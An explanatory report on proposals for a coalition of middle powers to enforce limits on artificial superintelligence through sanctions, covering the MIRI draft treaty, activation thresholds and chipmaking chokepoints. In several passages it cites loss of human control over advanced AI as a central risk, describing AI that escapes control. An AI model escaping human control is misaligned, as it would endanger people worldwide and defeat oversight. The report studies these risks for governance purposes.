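# Could a large bloc of countries enforce AI safety with sanctions? Proposals, leverage and the precedent of the Non-Aligned Movement

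## Why would countries outside the United States and China form a bloc on AI safety?

A sanctions bloc on AI safety would be a group of countries that agree on limits to the most dangerous AI development and commit in advance to jointly penalise any state that breaks them. No such bloc exists, but its proponents envisage one wider than the European Union and led by neither the United States nor China, whose companies make almost all *frontier AI*, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. *Sanctions* are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or assets meant to change another state's conduct. A *red line* is a defined AI activity, such as training a system above an agreed size, that triggers an agreed response when a state carries it out or permits it.

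Proponents most want to prevent the reckless building of *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work, including AI research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the step before ASI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

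The likely members are *middle powers*, countries with real economic or diplomatic weight that are neither the United States nor China. Definitions of the group differ. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for research proposals worth about $10 million, uses the term for countries such as the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines a middle power by position instead of wealth, as one that hosts no frontier developer but has a market, a regional following or a body of rules that affects how companies deploy their models. That definition includes Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile. A sanctions bloc limited to the richer countries would have most of the middle powers' industrial leverage but would leave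 out most of their population.

### How concentrated frontier AI is

American private investment in AI was about $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's reported $12.4 billion, according to Stanford figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money, so the true gap is smaller. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. The EU's tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, would total about €30 billion if all the private money arrives.

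Computing power, or compute, is similarly concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, and counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The research group Epoch AI found that the same five companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In May 2025 it estimated that the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects little change by 2031, with China at around 15%, Europe around 5% and the rest of the world around 11%, leaving just under 70% for the United States.

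China is much closer to the United States in models than in money. South Korea's science ministry, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, counts 59 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. But not all notable models are frontier models. Training compute is a better guide to who works at the frontier, and the United States and China account for nearly all of it, according to a chart by Dror Poleg with data to August 2026.

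A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The idea that countries outside the United States and China have any leverage starts from facts like this.

### Shared danger, smaller gains, no vote

The case for a bloc begins with the claim that an AI disaster would spread beyond the country that caused it. Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in a race between the United States and China: one side may lose, the race may start a war, or the winner may lose control of the AI it has built. Other countries have some stake in the first two dangers and as much stake as the two rivals in the third, since AI that escapes human control in California or Hangzhou endangers people in Lagos as much as people nearby.

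Another proposed reason is that countries outside the United States and China can expect fewer of AI's benefits. Anton Leicht, a critic of current middle-power policy whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that countries without a frontier AI developer suffer the technology's disruption but get few of its gains. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) adds that a middle power loses bargaining power abroad if American or Chinese companies automate large parts of its economy.

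Countries can agree completely about how dangerous AI is and still want different things, because they stand to gain different amounts from it. Let *p* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, *L* a country's loss if it does, and *G* its gain if it does not. Going ahead is worth it for that country when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, which is the same as *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). *L* is roughly equal for everyone, but *G* varies. Suppose, with invented values, that *L* is 100 and *G* is 50 for a leading country and 10 for a laggard. The leader should then accept a risk of catastrophe of up to one in three, and the laggard only up to one in eleven. The leader also worries that its rival will win if it stops alone, which the inequality leaves out.

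The argument is weakest on *G*, because a country that will never own a frontier company may still gain a great deal from using AI. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models with freely downloadable weights are already very cheap to run. The argument is much stronger against racing to superintelligence than against AI in general.

Countries might also form a bloc to gain a say in how AI models are developed. A handful of developers determine what a model can do when they train it. Schwab and colleagues describe a middle power's problem as having to govern models made elsewhere by companies that it can neither license nor tax. It can regulate how the models are used at home, but the companies don't need its permission to train them.

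### The forum proposal

A writer with the pseudonym chinscratch, in *chinscratch's quick takes*, a collection of short posts on the discussion site EA Forum, turned this conflict of interest into a plan. The post probably dates from around 2024: other entries in the collection fret about a contested US election and the return of a port strike. It takes up the idea of an international institution to build and govern AGI, which chinscratch calls "i-AGI", and the obvious difficulty that the countries in the lead may not want to hand that lead over. People usually describe the contest as the United States against China. The post suggests that leaders against laggards may be the more important division, and tells a story in six steps:

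1. People in laggard countries who worry about AI lobby their fellow citizens and diplomats to support an international AGI institution.
2. The diplomats come to see it as in their national interest, because many of their countries distrust both Washington and Beijing and all of them face the danger.
3. They form a bloc modelled on the Non-Aligned Movement, the forum of mostly formerly colonised states that joined neither side in the Cold War. The bloc calls for a pause in AI development, or for international control of it, and its diplomats draft the details, including when an air strike on a data centre would be justified.
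4. AI keeps advancing, more governments take fright, and the bloc grows. Campaigners for a pause win over politicians faster there than in America, where they constantly hear that China would not stop.
5. The bloc puts pressure on both superpowers, first by argument and later by sanctions, perhaps aimed at semiconductors or power generation.
6. The United States and China give in to that pressure and to the alarm of their own citizens. An international regime follows, with monitoring to catch cheats and rules that take away the reward for racing.

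The post is a sketch that chinscratch offers as one scenario among many, adding that a bloc might be unnecessary if a country like Singapore could broker a treaty between the two powers. Still, it is specific enough to test. Steps 1 and 2 rely on persuasion and assume that governments that understand the danger will rank it above their other interests in AI. Step 4 assumes that countries will join out of fear faster than others leave because of retaliation. Step 5 requires goods that the superpowers need and could not soon make themselves.

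Step 6 relies on both foreign pressure and domestic alarm, with no indication of how much each contributes. This gap matters because the bloc may add little if most of the pressure would come from frightened voters in America and China. If those voters stay calm, sanctions would have to supply nearly all the pressure on the world's two strongest economies.

Other proposals for stopping superintelligence start with the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), for example, proposes a treaty led by the two countries that would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications available. Such a treaty would include the countries that matter most from the first day. The bloc is a way for other countries to act if those two will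 not sign.

### The Vassal's Wager

Instead of joining a bloc, a country could align itself with a superpower, which is an older and easier strategy. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager" and argues that it is a poor bet.

The reasoning starts from AI that does AI research. Once the best system also makes the fastest improvements, the leader pulls further ahead and may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the power to get one's way in every field indefinitely. Superpowers that expect this will race to get there first. The paper predicts three possible endings: one side dominates the world, humans lose control of the AI, or one side sees that it is losing and attacks before it is too late.

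A middle power can do little to stop any of this by itself. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding what it needs, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains within a handful of years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but a nuclear threat is all or nothing and hard to tie to a clear line in software research. So a middle power allies itself with one side and hopes that its patron will reach ASI first, keep control of it, and avoid a catastrophic war on the way. The patron must then choose to respect its ally's sovereignty, when the ally has nothing left to offer or threaten. The paper particularly stresses that the ally would have no recourse, whatever the winner did.

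The strength of this argument depends almost entirely on whether the leader in AI would gain a decisive advantage. If AI progress levels off, or rivals can copy or blunt the leader's gains, allies keep their value and the wager looks like ordinary alliance politics. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats it as deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible, but expects security officials to worry about it more as AI improves. Rendall and colleagues also doubt part of the premise, because they judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

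Siding with a superpower also has immediate benefits. Chatham House, the London think tank, describes the United Arab Emirates as dependent on American technology but a valued partner rather than a vassal. It argues that siding with a superpower can be the most rational choice for states with acute security threats or little technical capacity. The main drawback it identifies is that the junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the patron's priorities shift. This account is compatible with the Vassal's Wager, because Chatham House is describing the world before superintelligence and the Vassal's Wager is about the world after it. Unfortunately for the bloc, governments have to choose before superintelligence, when the benefits of siding with a superpower are visible and the loss of recourse is still a forecast.

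### Why the European Union is not enough

The EU has the strongest law on frontier AI of any middle power. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and stricter duties if their models carry "systemic risk". Developers of these riskier models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. Schwab and colleagues, who mapped twenty jurisdictions as of July 2026, found no other that legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

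Enforcement is less certain. As adopted, the Act let the European Commission fine these developers from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Using this new power means confronting American companies, and Leicht describes the Act's implementation as repeatedly delayed and its enforcement against frontier developers as politically fragile.

Researchers disagree about how far the effect would spread beyond Europe if the Commission did use it. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's argument that European privacy law spread abroad because companies had to rebuild their data systems and saw no point in running laxer ones elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to its European customers. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models apply to the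 model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much, so companies that sign the code end up following it worldwide. Iradukunda's argument seems stronger for frontier models, since making a model safer for Europeans also makes it safer for its users elsewhere.

Even so, the Act only has leverage over developers that want to sell in Europe. A company can keep its most dangerous model off the European market and go on training it. The Act has no leverage over a government project with no customers, and it exempts military and national-security uses anyway. Sanctions on chips or machinery would act earlier, by restricting what developers need to build the model. The same collection of posts by chinscratch suggests that Europe could let ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, service only those chip factories whose customers follow the rules. A reply notes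 that the Dutch government, not the EU, controls those exports. The EU's market and its companies' products would make it a natural member of a wider bloc, but its product law cannot replace the bloc's sanctions.

### Fear of exclusion

The most serious doubt about the idea is that many governments may fear missing out on AI more than they fear its dangers. Schwab and colleagues observe that much AI policy in the twenty jurisdictions they studied aims to secure a fair share of the benefits through computing power, skills, local languages and industry, and that many governments find this more pressing than safety. Their concern grew in June 2026, when the United States used an export-control order to make the developer Anthropic bar foreigners from two of its models, which showed other governments that they could lose access to AI overnight.

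Most writers on middle-power strategy start from the fear that dependence will turn into subordination. To prevent this, the Brookings analysis recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their strengths, but it explicitly advises them against using their place in the chip supply chain to apply pressure. Forethought, a research group, is willing to use that pressure, even threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, but only to get American frontier AI. A safety bloc would use the same machines and materials as leverage to make the United States and China build less frontier AI.

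A country can hardly use the same threat to demand both access to the best models and a pause in their development. If the Netherlands or South Korea can win guaranteed access by promising to keep supplying parts, joining a campaign for a pause would mean giving up that bargain for a benefit that every other country would share. The forum proposal partly resolves this conflict, perhaps unintentionally, because its international institution would build AGI as well as restrain it. If members had a right to use the result, joining would address both the fear of being shut out and the fear of catastrophe, whereas a bloc that offered only a ban would address only the fear of catastrophe.

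## How would a coalition with sanctions work?

The forum proposal devotes a single step to sanctions. The most detailed attempt to work out that step is *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in late 2025. Its authors include Alex Amadori and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on ASI, and it builds on their earlier account of the Vassal's Wager. In a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, their co-author eva b describes the problem as how a few countries can press the rest to accept *verification* (methods for checking that a state is keeping to an agreement) if neither superpower wants it at the start.

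### Trade rules, red lines and penalties

Coalition members would place *export controls* on AI hardware and software. These are rules that ban selling certain goods, software or services abroad, or require a license to do so. Members would also restrict imports of AI services from non-members, in practice mostly American and Chinese services. Both restrictions would apply to every country outside the agreement, regardless of its conduct, so a non-member with no AI industry would lose access to members' chips just as China would. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. The chemical treaty is the closer match because it bars members from trading certain chemicals with countries that have not joined.

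The import limits would reduce frontier developers' revenue, but they would also restrict members' own access to American AI, which some of their governments already fear losing. A hospital in Madrid or a law firm in Seoul might have to give up the best models long before any superpower changed its policy.

Members would penalize dangerous conduct in addition to applying the trade rules. As a state's AI research outside the inspection system became more dangerous, they would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. The agreement would define the red lines in advance and specify a countermeasure for each, so that governments could see the consequences of crossing each one.

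All members would take each step together. If the Netherlands alone stopped selling chipmaking machines to American customers, the United States could direct all its retaliation at the Netherlands. Joint action is meant to spread the retaliation across the coalition, although a superpower could still punish one member harder than the rest.

In extreme cases, members of the agreement would go beyond economic isolation and claim a right to use force in self-defence. They would justify this by recognising the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. It is doubtful that international law allows this, and the claim may put off governments that would happily sign the trade rules.

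The plan includes military force because its authors do not expect sanctions to work at every stage. They think diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough early on. But once a superpower believes that ASI is close and would bring total victory, it may accept enormous temporary losses to build it, and even complete isolation could fail. Sanctions might still slow its programme while the members prepared a military deterrent. The plan would therefore require the smallest sacrifices now, when governments are least frightened, and it gets more dangerous the longer they wait.

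### The 20% conditions

These duties would not bind anyone until the treaty reached its *activation threshold*, the level of membership at which its obligations take effect. The signatories would together need at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. The Paris climate agreement had a similar double condition of 55 countries and 55% of greenhouse gas emissions.

The delay addresses the problem of who goes first. A single country that embargoed the United States would suffer for it and change nothing. With a threshold, a country can sign to show the others that it is willing, but has no obligations until enough of them have signed too. The proposal describes this as building common knowledge: each government knows that the others are willing, and knows that the others know this too. The threshold also keeps a small coalition from antagonising a superpower that it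 has no means of influencing.

However, it does not keep the signatures secret, so Washington or Beijing could pressure each signatory separately before the agreement took effect, when the signatories had not yet promised to help one another.

The table below compares possible coalitions with the threshold. A coalition would need roughly $23.4 trillion in GDP and 1.65 billion people, out of world totals of about $117 trillion and 8.2 billion. The GDP figures are the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates for that year, at market exchange rates, and the population figures are the United Nations' 2024 projections for 2025. "Rich democracies" means the EU, the UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. The mixed group is the EU, India, Japan, Canada, Brazil, Australia and the UK, which an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) names as a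 possible middle-power alliance. All shares are approximate.

| Membership | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Would the agreement take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich democracies without the United States | 32% | 9% | No, too few people |
| All members of the Non-Aligned Movement | 15% | 59% | No, too little GDP |
| Mixed group including the EU and India | 34% | 29% | Yes |
| The EU and India alone | 22% | 23% | Yes, narrowly |

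The rich democracies have about $37 trillion of GDP, far more than they need, but only about 780 million people, which is too few. A looser definition still doesn't include enough people. Emerson (2023) counted 14 countries other than the United States that have at least 20 million people each and belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Together they had 844 million people, about 10% of the world's population. All the OECD's members except the United States have only about 13%.

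Without India, the mixed group falls to about 11% of world population and fails. The rich democracies could replace India, but they would need something like Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together, and three of those four would not be enough. India could therefore demand a lot in return for signing, perhaps guaranteed access to computing power or weaker rules.

The Non-Aligned Movement has the opposite shortage. Its members produce about $18 trillion at market exchange rates, so they would need partners that produce about $6 trillion more, such as Japan and South Korea. But at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, the members have roughly a quarter of world GDP and would need no partners. A treaty would have to specify which measure to use. Market exchange rates seem the better choice, because the effect of sanctions depends on how much the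 members buy and sell abroad.

Neither condition measures leverage over AI. The Non-Aligned Movement plus the UK and Canada would narrowly meet both, yet that coalition would lack the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make the machines, materials and chips that frontier AI needs. A better threshold might require some of these countries by name. But each of those named could then block the agreement from taking effect, which may be why the conditions use broad measures of size.

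Past the threshold, the authors expect the coalition to keep growing, because each new member would make its market larger and staying outside it more expensive. Eventually either superpower could badly damage the other by joining, and the last holdout would be isolated from everyone else. A superpower that is losing the race might plausibly join, since that would help to stop its rival. It's much less plausible that the one in front would join, because it would be trading a lead that it thinks decisive for relief from sanctions.

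### The MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that could act only by consensus. Each would have a veto over the technical body that runs the inspections. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to follow once these two agree.

The draft has exact limits on training, which the summary of the middle-power agreement does not. It counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model:

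- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty would ban training altogether.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train without permission.
- For further training of models that already exist, the ban would begin at 10²³ FLOP.

Members would also have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared and monitored facilities. The authors chose that number to fit the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision they assume, and they suppose a developer gets half of this in practice, so 16 chips would manage about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. An undeclared cluster of that size would reach the lower training limit of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

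These limits would not stay safe as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit could achieve in three years what takes 27 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. This is probably its most intrusive provision, because governments would have to monitor thousands or tens of thousands of researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

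Members would not supply AI chips, or the machines for making them, to countries outside the treaty. A MIRI post about such countries also proposes banning imports of their AI services, so that their companies could not undercut members by skimping on safety. To encourage countries to join, it proposes offering them use of the members' computing clusters, technical assistance for poorer countries, and help with the cost of monitoring. A member could leave, but only after spending 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and it would remain subject to enforcement if it then raced to build ASI.

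The treaty calls its strongest enforcement measures "protective actions". A member may sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips, or use military force to destroy AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it may do so only after measures such as trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council have failed. It must keep the action proportionate and publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not use the action as a pretext to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to treat the action as aggression or retaliate. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an earlier version of the treaty article on these actions.

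MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this arrangement to a military alliance between former rivals who face a common threat. The comparison suits a treaty led by the two countries with the most AI and the most powerful economies, since almost every likely target would be weaker than the enforcers. But the main targets of the middle-power agreement would be stronger than any member. The promise not to retaliate would protect members from one another but not from the United States or China, which would not have made it.

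### What the middle-power agreement borrows

The two designs could fit together, and the middle-power proposal is intended to work that way. It leaves the inspection system largely to others and suggests Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft as a suitable model. Those articles cover limiting training, gathering chips into declared sites, tracking new chips, checking how developers use chips, banning certain research, and checking on researchers. The middle-power agreement would supply the pressure to join.

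A coalition without the United States and China could not easily adopt the inspection system in the MIRI draft, which relies on American and Chinese officials to approve training runs and on the two countries' intelligence services to watch each other. The coalition would need its own inspection body. That body could visit sites in Germany or India, but the most dangerous projects would probably be in the United States and China, where it would have no right of entry.

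The coalition could still learn much from outside. Scher and colleagues say data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and electricity demand, and they think intelligence services could probably find ones a tenth as large. Detection becomes doubtful below 1,000 chips. But satellite pictures don't show what the computers inside a building are doing, and the same chips can serve a finished model to customers, which the MIRI draft allows, or train a new one beyond the limit.

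Taiwan's chip factories pose a diplomatic problem for both designs, since many governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A coalition imposing sanctions on the United States could hardly count on American help with a similar arrangement.

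### Declaring a breach and ending the penalties

A coalition needs a way to decide that a state has crossed a red line. MIRI's enforcement article lets any member act when there is "credible evidence" of a project aimed at ASI, but it does not define what counts as credible. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

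A middle-power coalition could not let each member decide whether to impose sanctions, because its members have promised to escalate together. If the decision had to be unanimous, any government with a lot of trade to protect could block sanctions by doubting the evidence. If, hypothetically, 30 governments each had an independent 95% chance of accepting a sound accusation, all of them would accept it only about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). A majority vote would avoid this problem, but it would force the outvoted governments to join an embargo they had opposed. Sanctions could instead follow automatically from a technical body's decision. This would be the most predictable arrangement, but few governments are likely to let officials they don't control start a trade war with the United States.

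Evidence of a breach may be easy to find at first, because companies often announce their new models. But they may already have crossed the red line. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. If the coalition adopted that limit as a red line and applied it to existing practice, both superpowers would be in breach on the day the agreement took effect, before they could respond. A higher limit or a grace period would avoid this but would also let more capable models appear. Developers that expect sanctions also have a reason to stop announcing what they train, which would leave the coalition dependent on leaks and intelligence.

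If the line is exact, developers also know how far they can go without facing sanctions. A vague line might make them more cautious, but the members would find it harder to agree that someone had crossed it.

The coalition would also need rules for ending the penalties. Under the MIRI article, a protective action stops when the treaty's inspection agency certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the country taking the action decides that the threat has abated. Letting one country decide is sensible for a cyberattack, but it would allow a nervous government to abandon a joint embargo early. The middle-power agreement offers a more natural exit, since a state could in principle escape the sanctions by joining and accepting inspection. But if members kept an embargo in place until inspectors had checked every large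 data centre, the target would have little to gain from taking the first steps, and if they lifted it on a promise, the target could buy more chips.

It is also unclear what a state would have to undo to satisfy the coalition. A government can halt a training run, but a finished model is a set of files that its developer can copy and store almost anywhere. Scher and colleagues accept that once running a model is dangerous in itself, limits on training are no longer enough and governments must also control its use. The coalition would have to decide whether a superpower that had trained such a model could ever do enough, and how anyone would prove that no copy remained.

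## What could such a coalition withhold from the United States and China?

Sanctions on AI would work best at a *chokepoint*, a step in a supply chain where buyers have few suppliers and cannot quickly replace them. Chipmaking has several, many outside both the United States and China. Countries could also withhold minerals, electricity, customers, money and people, but the two powers could replace most of these more easily.

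The times in the table are rough estimates, and they assume that all the main holders outside the two powers act together.

| What members could withhold | Main holders | When AI development would slow | Closest substitutes | Main cost to the holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Germany, Japan | Over a year for new machines, months for servicing | None for the most advanced machines | Most of ASML's sales, if the halt covers its Asian customers |
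| Advanced chip manufacture | Taiwan | Three to six months | American factories, Samsung, China's SMIC | Export income and American protection |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | A few months | Micron in the US, CXMT in China | Export income and American protection |
| Critical minerals | China (refining), Congo, Indonesia, Chile (mining) | Months to years, depending on stockpiles | Other mines, stockpiles, recycling | Export income and mining jobs |
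| Data centre sites and power | Gulf states, Europe, Malaysia | At once, but only for chips on members' soil | Sites in the US and China | Foreign investment |
| Market access for AI services | EU, India, Japan | Months to years | Customers at home | Losing the best models |
| Capital | Gulf states, Norway, Singapore | Years, if at all | Other investors, company profits | Lower returns |
| Skilled people | India, Europe, Canada | Years | Researchers already abroad | Restrictions on their own citizens |

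### Machines, chips and memory

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the older immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres. ASML ships every EUV machine and 90% of immersion machines, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Japan's Nikon is ASML's only competitor in immersion machines.

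Germany could stop ASML almost as effectively as the Netherlands could. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors, and ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 warns that ASML could not stay in business if it lost Zeiss for a prolonged period. A LessWrong post, *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage*, concludes from this that the EU could halt frontier AI. Japan could also restrict chipmaking by withholding photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on each wafer, because Japanese firms make most of the world's supply.

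Substitutes for EUV are far off. Canon has worked for years on stamping circuits onto wafers instead of printing them with light, but its stamps wear out too quickly. ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* casts doubt on whether Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates or India could build a complete rival supply chain alone.

The Netherlands has less left to withhold from China, which has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019. China can still buy some immersion machines, and ASML expects it to provide about 20% of the company's sales in 2026. ASML's finance chief has warned that tighter American curbs would speed up China's work on its own machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. ASML has an interest in that argument, but investors take the possibility seriously. Equipment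 shares fell sharply in July on rumours of a Chinese breakthrough, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026).

Withholding Taiwan's chips would have a faster effect than withholding Dutch chipmaking machines. TSMC took a record 72.5% of world revenue from making chips to other companies' designs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026), which uses the same industry data. These figures understate Taiwan's leverage because they include older kinds of chip that many firms can make.

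The United States has a partial fallback in TSMC's factories in Arizona, Intel's plants and Samsung's in Texas, but none could replace Taiwan's output soon. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes a company increasingly open about its bargaining power, including towards Elon Musk's planned Terafab chip factory. But TSMC's power to charge more for scarce capacity is different from a government's willingness to forgo the income. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter. At an annual rate, this would equal roughly a fifth of Taiwan's 2025 GDP, although revenue and GDP measure different things.

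High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. MIRI names South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron as the three dominant makers. The two Korean firms had roughly four-fifths of the market in 2025. Nvidia cannot finish its leading AI chips without this memory, so a halt in Korean supply would reduce deliveries as soon as stocks ran out. Micron would keep some American production going, but it would need years to fill the gap. Both Korean firms also run large memory factories in China. Beijing could seize these factories, and they need American licences for their equipment.

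### Minerals, power, customers, money and people

China, one of the intended targets, controls the strongest mineral chokepoints. It refines most of the world's rare earths and nearly all its gallium, and it used its rare-earth controls against the United States in 2025. Many of the mines are in other countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, and in February 2025 it suspended exports to raise the price. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so a Congolese embargo would damage electric-car makers long before it slowed an AI company. Copper from Chile and Peru matters more for data centres and power lines, but copper has many other suppliers.

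Withholding data centre sites is the only measure that could directly stop chips already in use. A government can cut the electricity to any data centre on its territory, including one that an American company owns. However, Epoch AI's estimates for May 2025 put only about a tenth of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters outside the United States and China.

Middle powers could try to increase that share. Forethought recommends that they host data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, which would also strengthen AI companies in disputes with the American government. The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects this strategy in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), arguing that tying Europe's industry to American laboratories would deepen its capture by them. For a safety coalition, more data centres would give members more to switch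 off, but would first add to the computing power available for the AI race.

The coalition could also withhold its customers, which would give it broader leverage. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, according to Brookings, though only a small part of this is AI. Excluding American AI services would quickly reduce their developers' revenue, but American investors and customers might continue to fund training. Exclusion would have much less effect on Chinese developers that publish their models for free download, since they have little foreign revenue to lose and anyone can copy the files.

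Investors can deny a company new money, but selling its shares mostly transfers them to someone else. Governments could restrict the emigration of AI researchers, but liberal governments would be very unlikely to, and the restrictions would not affect researchers already in California. Since few people can advance the frontier of AI, as MIRI notes, paying some of them to do safety work at home might be more practical.

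### If lithography stopped

Suppose the Dutch government, with the coalition's backing, orders ASML to stop delivering and servicing machines for any factory that makes AI chips for American or Chinese companies. The order would have to cover factories in Asia. Taiwan, South Korea and China together accounted for almost 80% of ASML's sales in 2025, which leaves at most about a fifth for the United States. An embargo on deliveries to the United States would barely affect Nvidia's supply. To reach Nvidia, the Netherlands would have to cut off TSMC, which would punish Taiwan for what its customers do. If Taiwan were already a member of the coalition, it could stop making the chips, which would work much faster.

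If the coalition withheld EUV machines, new halls at chip factories would stand empty. AI laboratories would notice nothing for the first few weeks, because their data centres would keep running and finished chips would keep arriving. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, and buyers would have no spare supply to draw on. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reports that demand will exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028 and that customers are trying to order for 2030.

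Withholding servicing would have an effect sooner. The light source in an EUV machine fires a laser twice at each of 50,000 tin droplets every second. ASML's engineers work beside the machines, and they can learn some repairs only by experience. Servicing and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion, or 28% of ASML's revenue, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu. Without ASML's help, TSMC could do some repairs itself and take parts from idle machines, but its output would probably begin to fall within months. Nobody has cut off servicing on a large scale, so the speed of the decline is uncertain.

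The shortage would then take months to reach data centres. A wafer takes roughly three months to go through an advanced factory, and the finished chips still need to be packaged with memory, assembled into servers and installed. Clusters due within half a year would therefore mostly arrive on time, but later ones would be smaller or delayed. TSMC could protect AI customers for longer by giving them capacity that now makes phone processors.

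The invented figures below show why a cut-off slows the growth of computing power without reducing what is already installed. They start with 100 units installed and factories that can add 100 a year. New machines raise factory output by 30% a year. Without servicing, output halves every year, starting with the first. The figures ignore chips wearing out.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
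|---|---|---|---|---|
| No embargo | 100 | 200 | 330 | 499 |
| No new machines | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| No new machines or servicing | 100 | 150 | 175 | 188 |
| No new chips at all | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A ban on new machines alone takes three years to reduce the total by a fifth. Ending servicing as well reduces it by more than 60%, but even a complete stop to chip production leaves the original 100 units running. MIRI points out that chips eventually fail or become obsolete, but this would take years.

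The two powers could also take those chips away from ordinary customers and use them for a large training run. A cluster equal to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips would be only about 6% of the world total in the *AI Index Report 2026*. Better algorithms would let the same chips train more capable models each year. A lithography halt could prevent the enormous clusters that companies plan for the end of the decade, but it could not reliably prevent the next training run.

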